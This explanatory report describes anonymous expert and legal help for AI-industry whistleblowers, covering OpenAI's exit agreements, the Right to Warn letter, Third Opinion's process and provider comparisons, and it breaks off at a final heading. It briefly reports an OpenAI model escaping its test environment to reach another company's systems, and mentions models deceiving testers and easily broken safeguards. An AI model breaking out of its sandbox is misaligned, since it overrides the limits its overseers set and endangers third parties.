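# Anonymous Advice and Free Legal Help for AI Whistleblowers Before They Report

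## Why AI insiders seek advice before they report

A whistleblower in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry is someone with inside knowledge of a company who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. This report, or disclosure, passes non-public information to the employer's own reporting channel, a regulator, a journalist or the public. Pre-disclosure advice is guidance for insiders (current or former employees, contractors, or anyone else who knows the company from within) who have seen something troubling but have not yet decided what to do. Since 2024, a few independent non-profits have offered it to people who work on advanced AI. They arrange opinions from outside experts, discuss the options in confidence and provide lawyers pro bono (free of charge).

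### From first doubt to disclosure

An insider's doubt may concern something small or something large. *Third Opinion*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) page for a service that puts insiders' questions to outside experts, gives an example of each. AIWI is a non-profit that helps AI insiders. Its small example is a company that ignores concerns from red teaming, the deliberate attack on a model to expose its faults, and its large one is a company that makes massive progress in automating AI research without informing the public or setting up internal oversight. Some people hold only "a piece of the puzzle" and want a gut-check, according to *Psst*, the Whistleblowing International Network's profile of the support organisation of that name.

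An insider with a concern needs to know whether the matter is serious, and whether they may speak about it, to whom, and at what risk. Judging seriousness takes technical expertise and sometimes knowledge of what other companies do. The other questions depend on the insider's contracts and the law. The risks of reporting can include retaliation, which is dismissal or other harm done to a person because they raised a concern. Pre-disclosure advice addresses these questions and leaves the insider to decide whether to report. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* describes a process in which insiders consult experts first and lawyers afterwards. It expresses the hope that the experts' answers will settle the worry, so advice may succeed even when no report follows.

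An engineer may mention a worry to a manager just to find out whether it is serious, but the company may take it as a complaint. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*, a guide to legal grants, warns that raising a concern internally can already expose a person to retaliation, and urges insiders to contact a lawyer before they do anything. AIWI also says that most insiders look for support far too late. It gives no figures, and an organisation that provides early support has an obvious reason to believe this. Even so, insiders who seek advice early can get help with the wording of an email before they send it.

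Advisers can offer different kinds of secrecy, which are easily confused. Suppose a tenant suspects that her landlord is hiding dangerous wiring. If she calls a helpline without giving her name, she has anonymity because the adviser doesn't know who she is. If she tells a neighbour who knows her and promises not to tell anyone else, she has confidentiality, though a court could order him to testify. If she asks a lawyer for legal advice, she has attorney-client privilege, which generally stops anyone from demanding those communications as evidence. These protections can overlap, and the three organisations in AIWI's guide all offer a first consultation that is both anonymous and privileged.

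### What sets AI insiders apart

An engineer who finds a problem at an AI company may lack the advantages of a hospital accountant who finds that the hospital bills the government for treatments nobody received. The law plainly forbids such billing, and any competent accountant could confirm it. A lawyer may even take the accountant's case for a contingency fee, which is only a share of any money the case brings in.

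The conduct that worries an insider may be legal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose routine internal tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to circumvent, and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold write that a prosecution might succeed after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. They doubt that an employee fired for confidentially telling a government agency would have any legal recourse.

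Something close to the invented case has since happened. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, through a previously unknown vulnerability. The article argues that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Koch founded AIWI and the article argues for a bill, but it reads the law as Bullock and Arnold do. A California law signed in 2025 protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, but the gap remains for warnings about lesser risks.

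Bullock and Arnold point out that often the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks are those who helped build it. An insider's colleagues can follow the technical argument, but they work for the same company and have their own shares at stake. A university researcher may be just as able but lacks the facts, which the insider may not be free to share. In the cyberattack example, the danger depends on whether the safeguards would hold. Competent people could disagree about that, so an insider might give up a career over a false alarm.

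An insider may also be bound by a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing the employer's confidential information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the employer. According to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), these agreements may make it unsafe to ask a friend or an outside expert whether a worry is reasonable. Courts might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit alone can keep people quiet. To learn whether the agreement is binding, the insider has to show it to someone who can interpret it, and some agreements have made even that seem risky.

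Fear of retaliation also leads insiders to seek advice, partly because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Employees watching such a dispute cannot tell which account is true, so they have to plan for the possibility that raising concerns could get them fired.

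### The OpenAI exit agreements

These pressures became public through an episode that began when Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed.

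OpenAI's standard papers for departing staff included an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who obtained the text for Vox and reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence broke it. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and put his equity at roughly $1.7 million, though press estimates reached nearly $2 million.

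According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo confirmed on 11 May 2024, in a comment on the online forum LessWrong, that he had not signed the agreement and that the shares came to about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI and was not yet sure what he would want to say. So he put most of his family's wealth at risk before he had settled on any disclosure. Refusing to sign did not free him entirely, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

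Piper's article appeared on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. According to AIWI's summary, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the clawback terms and signed off on them. On 23 May the company sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles carried, saying that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not a person had signed the exit papers. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from those papers and to release former staff from it, unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

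Press coverage brought about this retreat, and the law contributed little. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other AI company could propose similar terms. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong estimate cited by AIWI, and the secrecy clause meant that they could not safely ask a former colleague whether the terms were normal. AIWI's Third Opinion page now includes nearly the same question as a model for insiders: what kind of non-disparagement agreement, tied to vested equity on exit, would be out of line with the market or possibly illegal?

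### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories, four of them still employed there, withheld their names. The letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak duties to share it with governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. It also argues that confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be failing to address them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks are "not yet regulated".

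The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism through a person's equity or other vested benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise";
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
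- not to retaliate against people who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed.

They attached a concession to the last of these. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, insiders should use it before going public.

The request for an independent organisation is the most relevant to pre-disclosure advice, and existing services meet it only in part. The signatories wanted companies to help provide a channel for raising concerns with such an organisation. Non-profits set up the existing services without waiting for the companies, and much of their work is giving advice. Third Opinion even tells users not to include confidential information.

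Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free, but according to AIWI he approached Kokotajlo only after the Vox story, when the refusal to sign was already public. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record and that employees could use an anonymous integrity hotline, among other channels. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained about the company's non-disclosure agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to regulators, and that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports.

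### How the services appeared

Help for technology workers in general predates help specifically for AI insiders. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers free of charge since 2017, and The Tech Worker Handbook, created by Ifeoma Ozoma, collects legal, media and security guidance for workers who are deciding whether to speak out. AI insiders could also turn to individuals they had heard of. *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, a 2024 online post, offered lab staff informal advice, mentioned Piper as someone happy to talk to potential whistleblowers, and expressed a wish for a real system of anonymous communication.

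Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Its whistleblower fund pays legal expenses in US cases about AI safety, and its attorneys give privileged advice before, during or after a disclosure. It is unclear whether the fund still operates. AIWI lists it as open to enquiries, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive, so an insider would need to ask LASST directly.

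Psst was founded in September 2024 and serves technology and government workers. On 20 January 2025, it opened the Safe, an online deposit box where Psst's lawyers hold a person's concern until someone else submits a similar one, as TIME reported. The Berlin non-profit OAISIS launched Third Opinion on 12 December 2024. By July 2025, OAISIS had renamed itself the AI Whistleblower Initiative and was leading a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). According to the November 2025 version of its guide to legal grants, LASST, Psst and The Signals Network will all talk to people who have not yet disclosed anything.

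### Four views of the first step

The services and the companies differ on what a worried insider should do first. Third Opinion is based on the view that the insider should ask independent experts whether there is any cause for concern, in terms general enough to reveal no secrets. AIWI's guide to legal grants takes the view that the insider should see a lawyer before doing anything else, because even a cautious first move can breach a contract or invite retaliation. Psst's Safe is based on the idea that the insider should deposit the concern and wait for others who share it, so that nobody has to be the first to speak up alone. Company hotlines such as OpenAI's are based on the view that the insider should raise the concern internally, where people who know the system can investigate and fix any problem without secrets leaving the firm.

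## Asking independent experts without revealing the secret

AIWI argues that insiders should ask experts first, because someone who doesn't know whether a practice is dangerous cannot sensibly decide whether to risk a job over it. It designed Third Opinion to help insiders find out without leaking confidential information. If the experts find nothing to worry about, the insider avoids a needless risk and the company avoids a false alarm. AIWI says it shares the companies' interest in this, because a worried employee might otherwise leak something that turns out not to matter.

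In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Koch said that nobody is sure what counts as acceptable in areas such as internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself, often before releasing it. Roughly half of the insiders who had answered AIWI's survey by then had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. That figure is rough, because Koch did not say how many people responded and AIWI had found some of them through its own network. The wider research behind the service has a similar weakness. OAISIS said at the launch that a year of research had shown that the lack of a trusted, neutral resource was a major obstacle, but according to Koch, that research drew on 170 governance researchers and only "some insiders".

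The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, was in this position in late 2022, when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and found that the version with safety measures was trivially easy to break. OpenAI would not answer his questions, so he asked friends in AI safety whether this was as bad as it looked. They thought it sounded concerning, and one suggested going to the board. He did, and OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. Labenz, who has since donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, believes that OpenAI would not have had that reason if he had used a confidential service, and that without his friends he might have gone to the press. Informal consultation is still risky. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly sharing information outside the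 company, which they dispute.

The story's ending is less favorable to AIWI's case. When ChatGPT came out, Labenz saw that OpenAI had better control measures than it had told him about, and concluded that its silence had made things look worse than they were. His friends had no way to know this. Outside experts can judge whether a practice is worrying as described, but they can't check whether the description is complete.

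### From question to answer

Third Opinion accepts questions from people who can say yes to four things:

- The question concerns the development or deployment of frontier AI models, meaning the most advanced ones.
- Behind it is a concern that the organisation is acting against the public interest, or may do so.
- The concern is not yet public.
- The person is worried about approaching the relevant experts directly.

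AIWI interprets the service's scope broadly. Its list of topics includes signs that a model is deceiving its testers, doubts about whether a shutdown mechanism works, non-compete clauses, marketing claims and hidden lobbying. Anyone unsure whether a question fits can submit it anyway, and AIWI will say if it is out of scope. Lawyers and journalists who are helping an insider can also use the service.

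The insider sends the question through a web form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The form gives the insider login details, which they must keep to read the reply. AIWI stores no email addresses and cannot notify users of replies, so it asks them to log in every day or two.

The team then arranges a call over anonymous calling software and asks the insider to leave the camera off and not give a real name. The insider doesn't have to name their employer, but must confirm that they are honestly looking for help. They must also say what type of organisation they work for, so that AIWI can avoid experts with ties to it. On the call, the team and the insider refine the question and discuss who should answer it.

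AIWI says it probably won't already have a suitable expert, so it recruits experts for each question. They may be academics, lawyers, think-tank staff or independent researchers, as long as they have no meaningful involvement with an organisation related to the insider's. In technical fields, the insider often knows best whom to ask and can suggest names. By default, the insider doesn't learn who the experts are, though an expert may agree to be named. The insider can insist that only named experts see the question.

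Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see anything. They may not share the question or the exchange that follows, or reveal that the question came through Third Opinion. AIWI also tells them never to advise anyone to break a contractual obligation. An expert may therefore call a practice alarming, but should not urge the insider to hand over test results covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

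AIWI passes the answers back through the same tool, which the insider can also use to send follow-up questions. The insider can stop at any point without giving a reason. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or earlier on request.

If the worry remains, AIWI offers to introduce the insider to a support organisation whose lawyers can hear the confidential details under legal privilege, which Third Opinion cannot offer. Where the law permits, AIWI will also introduce the experts to those lawyers, so an expert who answered an abstract question might then be able to help with the real case. This is meant to overcome insiders' reluctance to approach a lawyer. Koch says they often doubt that a lawyer would understand the problem, and AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, acknowledges that most of those listed have no AI expertise of their own. One of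 them, the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk, is willing to bring Third Opinion's experts into AI cases, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V*.

AIWI's directory recommends Third Opinion to people who suspect a problem or are unsure whether there is one. It says that people who already believe they have found a problem can go straight to a support organisation.

### Tom and Omega AI Labs

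AIWI illustrates the process with the invented example of Tom, an employee at Omega AI Labs. Tom notices that Omega doesn't publish its evaluations, which are tests of what its models can do and how they behave. He feels this may be inadequate for a company of Omega's size, but he isn't sure whether he is overreacting, and he doesn't want outsiders to learn of the practice. He submits the question "Should my lab publish their model evals?" and checks back two days later.

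An expert could say little in response, because whether a lab should publish depends on facts Tom can't share, such as what the tests measured and whether the results would help an attacker. So in the call, Tom and the team work out a better question. They ask which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its capability evaluations, when it should and shouldn't publish them, and what public precedents the leading labs have set.

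An expert would have needed to know about Omega to answer the original question. With the new version, the expert only supplies criteria, and Tom applies them to Omega in private. Suppose the experts reply that a lab may withhold results that would help someone build a weapon but should publish the rest. Tom can check Omega's unpublished tests against that rule without revealing their contents to anyone outside.

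Tom names two independent researchers whose opinion he would like, and the team knows of a third. Their answers arrive over three weeks. Tom uses them to persuade his own team to change its policy, so the matter is settled inside the company without a lawyer or an outside disclosure.

AIWI picked an easy case, because anyone can see whether a lab has published evaluations and compare that with other labs' practice. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, with its easily circumvented safeguards, would be much harder to ask about. Experts could explain how strong the safeguards on such a model ought to be. But to find out whether these particular safeguards would hold, somebody has to examine or attack them, and the insider may not reveal their design. The insider would learn the standard, which is better than having none, but would have to judge alone whether the safeguards meet it, and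 that is the hardest part.

### Three ways to phrase a question

AIWI offers templates for turning a concern into a question an expert can answer. The table applies them to one of AIWI's example concerns, a company that doesn't follow up on its red team's findings. The sample questions in the last column are invented.

| Template | What the insider wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | What control would be appropriate under given conditions, and which signs would call for immediate escalation | How serious must a red-team finding be before a company should delay a release to fix it? |
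| Benchmark | What leading AI labs have done, and what would fall far below standard | What have leading labs published about how they follow up red-team findings? |
| Evaluation | How worrying a behaviour is in a given context, and what would make it more or less so | How worrying is it if a company releases a model while serious findings remain open? |

AIWI also suggests telling the experts which aspects to disregard, so they don't spend effort on a part of the problem the insider already understands.

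The team steered Tom towards threshold questions because they need the fewest private facts. Benchmark questions are nearly as safe, but AIWI warns that the answers will draw only on public information. If companies keep their practices secret, experts may not know what is normal. If the whole industry is careless, an insider may wrongly take comfort in learning that their employer is no worse than its rivals. An evaluation question comes closest to what the insider wants to know, but the quality of the answer depends on the context the insider gives, which can reveal their identity.

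### What each detail gives away

In its question policy, AIWI tells insiders to leave out confidential and personal information and to word the question so that it doesn't identify them or their organisation. Within those limits, it asks them to be as specific as possible, because a vague question may get generic answers or none.

The details in a question can quickly narrow down who wrote it. Koch guessed in The Cognitive Revolution that "a few thousand individuals globally" are close enough to the most critical risks to notice them. Suppose there are 3,000, and a reader knows only that one of them wrote the question. Each detail rules out the people it doesn't fit. The shares in the calculation below are invented.

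| Detail in the question | Share of the remaining people it fits | People who could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,000 |
| The asker works on evaluations | 1 in 10 | 300 |
| The company released a model in the past two months | 1 in 3 | 100 |
| The tests concerned cyberattacks | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| A manager stopped the tests after a bad first result | 1 in 10 | 2 |

None of these details is a name or a trade secret, and each alone fits many people, but together they narrow 3,000 people to two suspects: 3,000 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 2. Each fraction is the share of the remaining people who fit the next detail. Even if each detail fit half of the remaining people, eleven would be enough to narrow 3,000 people to one or two.

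Some details are more useful to an expert than others. The recent release date adds almost nothing to the expert's judgment of whether it was wrong to stop the tests. If the insider drops it and the other shares stay the same, the group grows from two people to six. Dropping the subject of the tests instead would leave ten, but an expert who doesn't know whether the tests were about cyberattacks or rude jokes can't say much about how serious the danger is. Dropping both leaves 30. An insider should therefore check, for each detail in a draft, whether the expert's answer would change without it.

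The calculation understates the insider's risk, because the person reading the question may know far more than an outsider does. A manager who remembers stopping the tests would start from the people who knew about it, perhaps eight rather than 3,000, and might guess from there. In its policy, AIWI tells insiders to imagine that a knowledgeable member of their team is reading the question, and to consider whether that person could identify the source. The Third Opinion team also checks each question before any expert sees it. But if the insider hasn't named the employer, the team can't know which innocent-looking phrase a colleague would recognise. The insider mostly has to judge that, and also has to decide which facts are confidential, perhaps without anyone having explained the contract.

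Insiders can partly avoid this problem by asking how the answer would differ across several cases, without saying which is theirs. In the example, the insider could ask when it is acceptable to stop a test early, and whether it matters if the test concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. The expert can then address the real case without learning which one it is. This makes the question longer, and the expert will usually answer each part in less detail.

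This works only if the real case looks ordinary among the others. An engineer who has watched a model do something that nobody outside the company has described can't hide it in a list, because only someone who had seen it would think to include it. AIWI lists unexpected behaviours and "novel risk patterns" among the topics it covers, but these are the hardest to ask about safely. Third Opinion is probably much better suited to questions about a company falling short of known good practice than to questions about a danger nobody has seen before.

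Follow-up questions increase the risk of exposure, because an expert can combine details from different messages. So the insider has to consider what all the messages reveal together. Suggesting which experts to ask can also provide clues to the insider's identity. If Tom is the only person at Omega who reads the work of the two researchers he suggests, anyone who learns of the suggestion may guess that it came from him.

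AIWI faces a milder version of the same problem in its own research. Every question in its 2026 survey of insiders is optional, including the one about the employer's name, but AIWI tells respondents that more detail will give a more accurate picture of the industry. An insider who leaves out a detail makes the survey results slightly less precise, but may get the wrong advice if they do the same in a question to Third Opinion.

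### Slow answers and false comfort

AIWI warns that answers can take multiple weeks, although the team will try to hurry if the matter is urgent. Tom's three-week wait would be too long for an engineer who objects to a release planned for Friday. AIWI also deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, the same length as Tom's wait. Its page doesn't define inactivity, so a waiting insider has good reason to log in regularly.

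AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert's assessment will be correct. It can't do much about a lack of experts on the most specialised questions, where the few people who understand the subject may all work for the companies involved.

Experts may also let a question inform their own research and publications, provided that nobody can tell from the result that the conversation took place. AIWI argues that a stricter promise would be unrealistic, since a suitable expert was very likely already working on the problem. It also presents this as a benefit, because insiders can direct independent safety researchers towards the questions that worry practitioners. The risk of exposing the insider is small for a common concern but larger for an unusual one, because a colleague who heard the insider raise it might later notice a paper about it. The experts' promise of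 confidentiality helps, but AIWI relies first on wording the question so that it contains nothing identifying.

AIWI's argument covers false alarms more than false reassurance. Insiders may leave out the most important fact, either because it would identify them or because they don't realise it matters. The experts would then give an honest answer to a milder problem, and neither side would notice. AIWI's evaluation template can remedy this if insiders use it, since it has them ask the expert what circumstances would make the behaviour more worrying. An expert might then reply that a practice is fine unless the company has already seen the safeguard fail. That is far more useful than a reply that the practice is fine, because the insider may know that the safeguard failed last month.

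### Who runs the service, and how many use it

AIWI had published this procedure by August 2025, and its online overview in mid-2026 kept the same order of question, expert answers and handover to lawyers. The service's page only summarises the terms for experts. The full text is in a separate document titled *Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen* (German for "general terms and conditions"), which a cautious insider would read before relying on the summary.

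It is less clear which legal body is responsible for the questions. AIWI was a project hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk in 2025, and it still described the association as its host in mid-2026. But a privacy notice from the same year lists AIWI, at an address on Old Street in London, as the data controller, the party legally responsible for people's personal data. The two statements may be compatible, because the notice covers a mailing list for AIWI's courses and does not mention Third Opinion, and a project with a German host can use a London address. AIWI says that Third Opinion's server is in Germany. Still, which body is responsible could affect which country's courts can demand the data, so an insider with a sensitive question should ask AIWI who holds the data before sending any details.

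AIWI has published no figures on how many people have used Third Opinion, how many questions found an expert or how long the answers took. Someone deciding whether to send a question would benefit from knowing what share of earlier ones got an answer, and AIWI could publish yearly totals without identifying anybody. For now, the only indications of the wait are AIWI's warning of multiple weeks and the three weeks in Tom's invented case. Low use wouldn't prove that the service had failed, since, as Labenz told Koch in The Cognitive Revolution, nobody ever calls if everything goes well at the companies. Koch replied that AIWI has no target of a thousand whistleblowers, doesn't want zero either, and mainly wants to be ready.

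## Seeing a lawyer first

Third Opinion can tell Tom when a lab ought to publish its evaluations, but not whether he may keep a copy of the unpublished results, whether his manager is the right person to tell, or how long he has to complain if Omega fires him. An insider who guesses wrong can lose legal protection that technical advice won't restore. In its guide to legal grants, AIWI therefore recommends a lawyer in virtually every situation, even for people who are "just exploring" their options.

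### Early mistakes that are hard to undo

An insider who wants proof may start by copying files. According to AIWI, LASST won't support anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking or by tricking others into giving access. An engineer who borrows a colleague's login to save test results might lose both their job and LASST's help. Whistleblower Aid, a US non-profit whose lawyers represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, generally can't defend people who already face criminal charges, but it could have advised the engineer before they accessed the files.

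Telling the wrong person first can be just as harmful, and the right person depends on the country. Whistleblower Aid urges people to contact its lawyers first, because those who start with their employer, or anyone else who has no duty of confidentiality, are more likely to suffer retaliation. In Germany, skipping the employer can be a mistake. According to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Consulting for Whistleblowers*, a 2011 European Court of Human Rights judgment about Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, requires employees to report illegal practices to a superior first and lets them go public only if that is not possible. A 2023 German law now lets employees go straight to official reporting offices, but it still restricts going to the press.

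Legal deadlines can also pass before an insider knows they exist. Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that has defended US whistleblowers for over 40 years, warns that some legal claims expire after 30 days and others after three years. Some must go to a government agency before a court. Tom's three-week wait for the experts would take 21 days of a 30-day limit. These deadlines matter most once retaliation has begun. Someone who hasn't spoken up or suffered retaliation usually has no claim to lose yet, and can ask experts first if the danger isn't urgent.

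What insiders tell AIWI gives some support to its belief that they seek help too late. AIWI often hears, even from people already filing disclosures, that no specialised support exists and that they can only go to a journalist or a lawyer. Others think they must be certain before they get in touch. Psst tries to reach these people with a notice, *Psst… do you work at a tech or AI company?*, offering free legal advice to workers who are "not 100% sure it's a big deal". None of this shows how many people lost protection by waiting.

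Legal advice can also lead to better technical advice. AIWI points out that a lawyer can bring in experts under attorney-client privilege. LASST's grants can pay for technical consultants when the legal work calls for them. Within the limits of privilege, such an expert might be able to consider the actual safeguards at Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which Third Opinion's experts can't do.

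### From the first message to a signed agreement

The first message should tell a lawyer little more than they need to reply. LASST asks for a very high-level description, a way to reply and times when the person is free for a call. It asks people to leave out classified information, anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to their employer, and anything that may be illegal to possess. A message like this would do: "I work for an AI company in California and have a concern about safety testing. I haven't raised it with anyone. I'd like to know my options before I do, and I'm free most evenings."

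The other two providers ask for different information. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, insiders should describe their concern, because the message goes through an encrypted form that only Psst's legal team can read. Insiders who want an immediate consultation must also tick a box, or Psst will hold the concern until a similar one arrives. The Signals Network asks for a short timeline, the kind of help the person needs and their goal. Neither accepts attachments in a first message. An insider therefore shouldn't send the same message to all three providers, because the detail that Psst needs could break LASST's rule.

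All three tell insiders to avoid work devices, work networks and work email. The Signals Network's *Contact Us* also warns against using AI to write the request, because it is not secure and may jeopardise legal privilege. People who use chatbots all day could easily make this mistake, and it would be worst for someone whose employer runs the chatbot.

Insiders can first contact seven of the eight providers in AIWI's guide and directory without giving their name. Whistleblower Aid, for example, takes first contacts through SecureDrop, a system for anonymous messages, while it assesses whether it can help, according to its *SecureDrop* page. The exception is Government Accountability Project, whose *Online Intake Application* requires people to give their name, address, employer and duties, and to say who did what. The organization might not review an incomplete form. It accepts no documents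 at this stage and may destroy any it receives unasked.

Lawyers also have to check for conflicts of interest, because US professional rules generally stop them from representing one client against another without consent. To check, they usually need the employer's name and perhaps the names of colleagues, even if the caller stays anonymous. A non-profit that represents only whistleblowers is unlikely to have an AI company as a client, but it may already be helping another insider there. That becomes a problem if one insider accuses the other of, for example, falsifying test results. A large private firm is more likely to have worked for the company.

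An adviser's public campaigns can also matter, even where they create no formal conflict. Three LASST staff, including its founder, signed Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), which criticises how OpenAI has kept the promises it made to two state attorneys general when it restructured. Some OpenAI insiders will see this as proof that LASST understands the company. An insider who hopes to resolve a concern quietly might want to ask how LASST separates legal advice from advocacy.

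The advice starts with the insider's evidence and aims. Whistleblower-Netzwerk asks people to separate what they presume from what they know, and what they know from what they could lawfully prove in court. It then asks what they want to achieve, what risks they accept and whether they want to act openly. The plan depends on their answers. For example, an engineer who wants to delay next month's release needs to report to someone who can act within weeks, but one who wants a past failure on record can take longer to choose a regulator and prepare a complaint.

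A consultation alone doesn't make the lawyer the insider's representative. Government Accountability Project represents someone only after it has confirmed this in writing and the client has signed a retainer, the agreement that hires the lawyer. It can take up to a month to review an application, and it doesn't warn applicants about deadlines. The review could use up a 30-day limit, so anyone who has already suffered retaliation should ask another lawyer about deadlines in the meantime.

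A provider that declines a case may refer the insider elsewhere. Psst might suggest an employment lawyer in the insider's own jurisdiction. Government Accountability Project's *Referral Network & Co-Counsel Partnerships* describes a list of experienced lawyers from whom the organization takes no referral fees. It also stresses that a refusal doesn't mean a case lacks merit, since the organization can't accept every case that fits its mission.

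The insider can stop at any point. AIWI says support organisations never require a disclosure, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk promises to accept a decision to stay silent. Someone who has signed with a private firm should check what they would owe if they left the firm.

### Law firms, staff lawyers and advice lines

Whistleblower Aid, Government Accountability Project and WHISPeR represent clients with their own lawyers. WHISPeR, the Whistleblower and Source Protection Program, mainly defends people who have worked in national security and intelligence agencies, including Edward Snowden. AIWI's *Whisper* lists purely corporate whistleblowers as a poor fit for the program, so WHISPeR would suit an insider worried about an intelligence agency's use of a model better than one worried about a product launch. LASST and Psst employ lawyers who advise insiders and help them find other lawyers. The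 Signals Network has lawyers whom people can contact directly, and it also matches people with outside counsel.

Protect, a British charity, is not a law firm and can't represent anyone. The charity's advisers have legal qualifications or experience and work under a qualified solicitor, according to AIWI's *Protect*.

It is less clear whether Whistleblower-Netzwerk offers free legal advice. AIWI says it does and names two legal counsel, one of them a former senior prosecutor. The association says that it gives no binding legal advice and that its volunteers have no legal right to refuse to testify. Its *Beratungskonzept Kurzfassung* (2020), a short German version of its policy, likewise describes general advice and referrals. The English version mentions "fee-based legal consulting" at a later stage, although AIWI lists no fees. The association's own, more cautious account is safer for an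 insider to rely on. The association lets people withhold their name and employer and describe their case as hypothetical.

Location matters within the United States as well, because lawyers need a licence for each state where they practise. OpenAI is based in San Francisco. AIWI's directory lists Psst's lawyers as licensed in California, New York and Washington DC, but it doesn't list California for Whistleblower Aid, Government Accountability Project or WHISPeR. Lawyers at those three organisations can still handle many federal matters, and Whistleblower Aid works with outside co-counsel, but a question about a California employment contract may also need a lawyer licensed there.

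Some providers also turn away cases in which nobody has broken the law. AIWI's *Government Accountability Project* excludes cases with no legal dimension, and Protect excludes concerns that are purely about the public interest. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* is contradictory, since it includes cases with no clear law-breaking but excludes cases with no suspected law-breaking. Psst is more open to such cases. It says it has significant experience with concerns about conduct that may be legal, and it helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, expose the scale of the company's AI contracts with oil companies. An insider at Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company would probably do best to start with Psst or LASST.

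The table shows what the insider pays and which of the insider's costs each provider can pay. Where the providers' own terms differ from AIWI's profiles, the table uses the providers' terms.

| Provider | Jurisdiction | Fees | Anonymous first consultation | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | US | None | Yes | Legal costs only, including outside lawyers and related technical experts, if the fund is open |
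| Psst | US and UK; funding requests from anywhere | None | Yes | Court, living, security and mental health costs; limited help with outside lawyers |
| The Signals Network | US and international | None | Yes | Legal, short-term living, relocation, security, mental health, career and media costs |
| Whistleblower Aid | US, with co-counsel abroad | None, except a small share of some government rewards | Yes | No grants |
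| Government Accountability Project | US | About $85 to $175 an hour; free for clients who are unemployed and without resources | No | No grants of its own; contacts through its network |
| WHISPeR | US | None | Yes | No client grants listed |
| Protect | UK | None | Yes | No grants listed |
| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Germany | None for its own advice; later legal advice may cost money | Yes | No grants of its own; contacts through its network |

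AIWI will help an insider choose between them. That conversation isn't privileged, so AIWI asks people to say nothing about the concern itself.

### What a case costs and what it can pay

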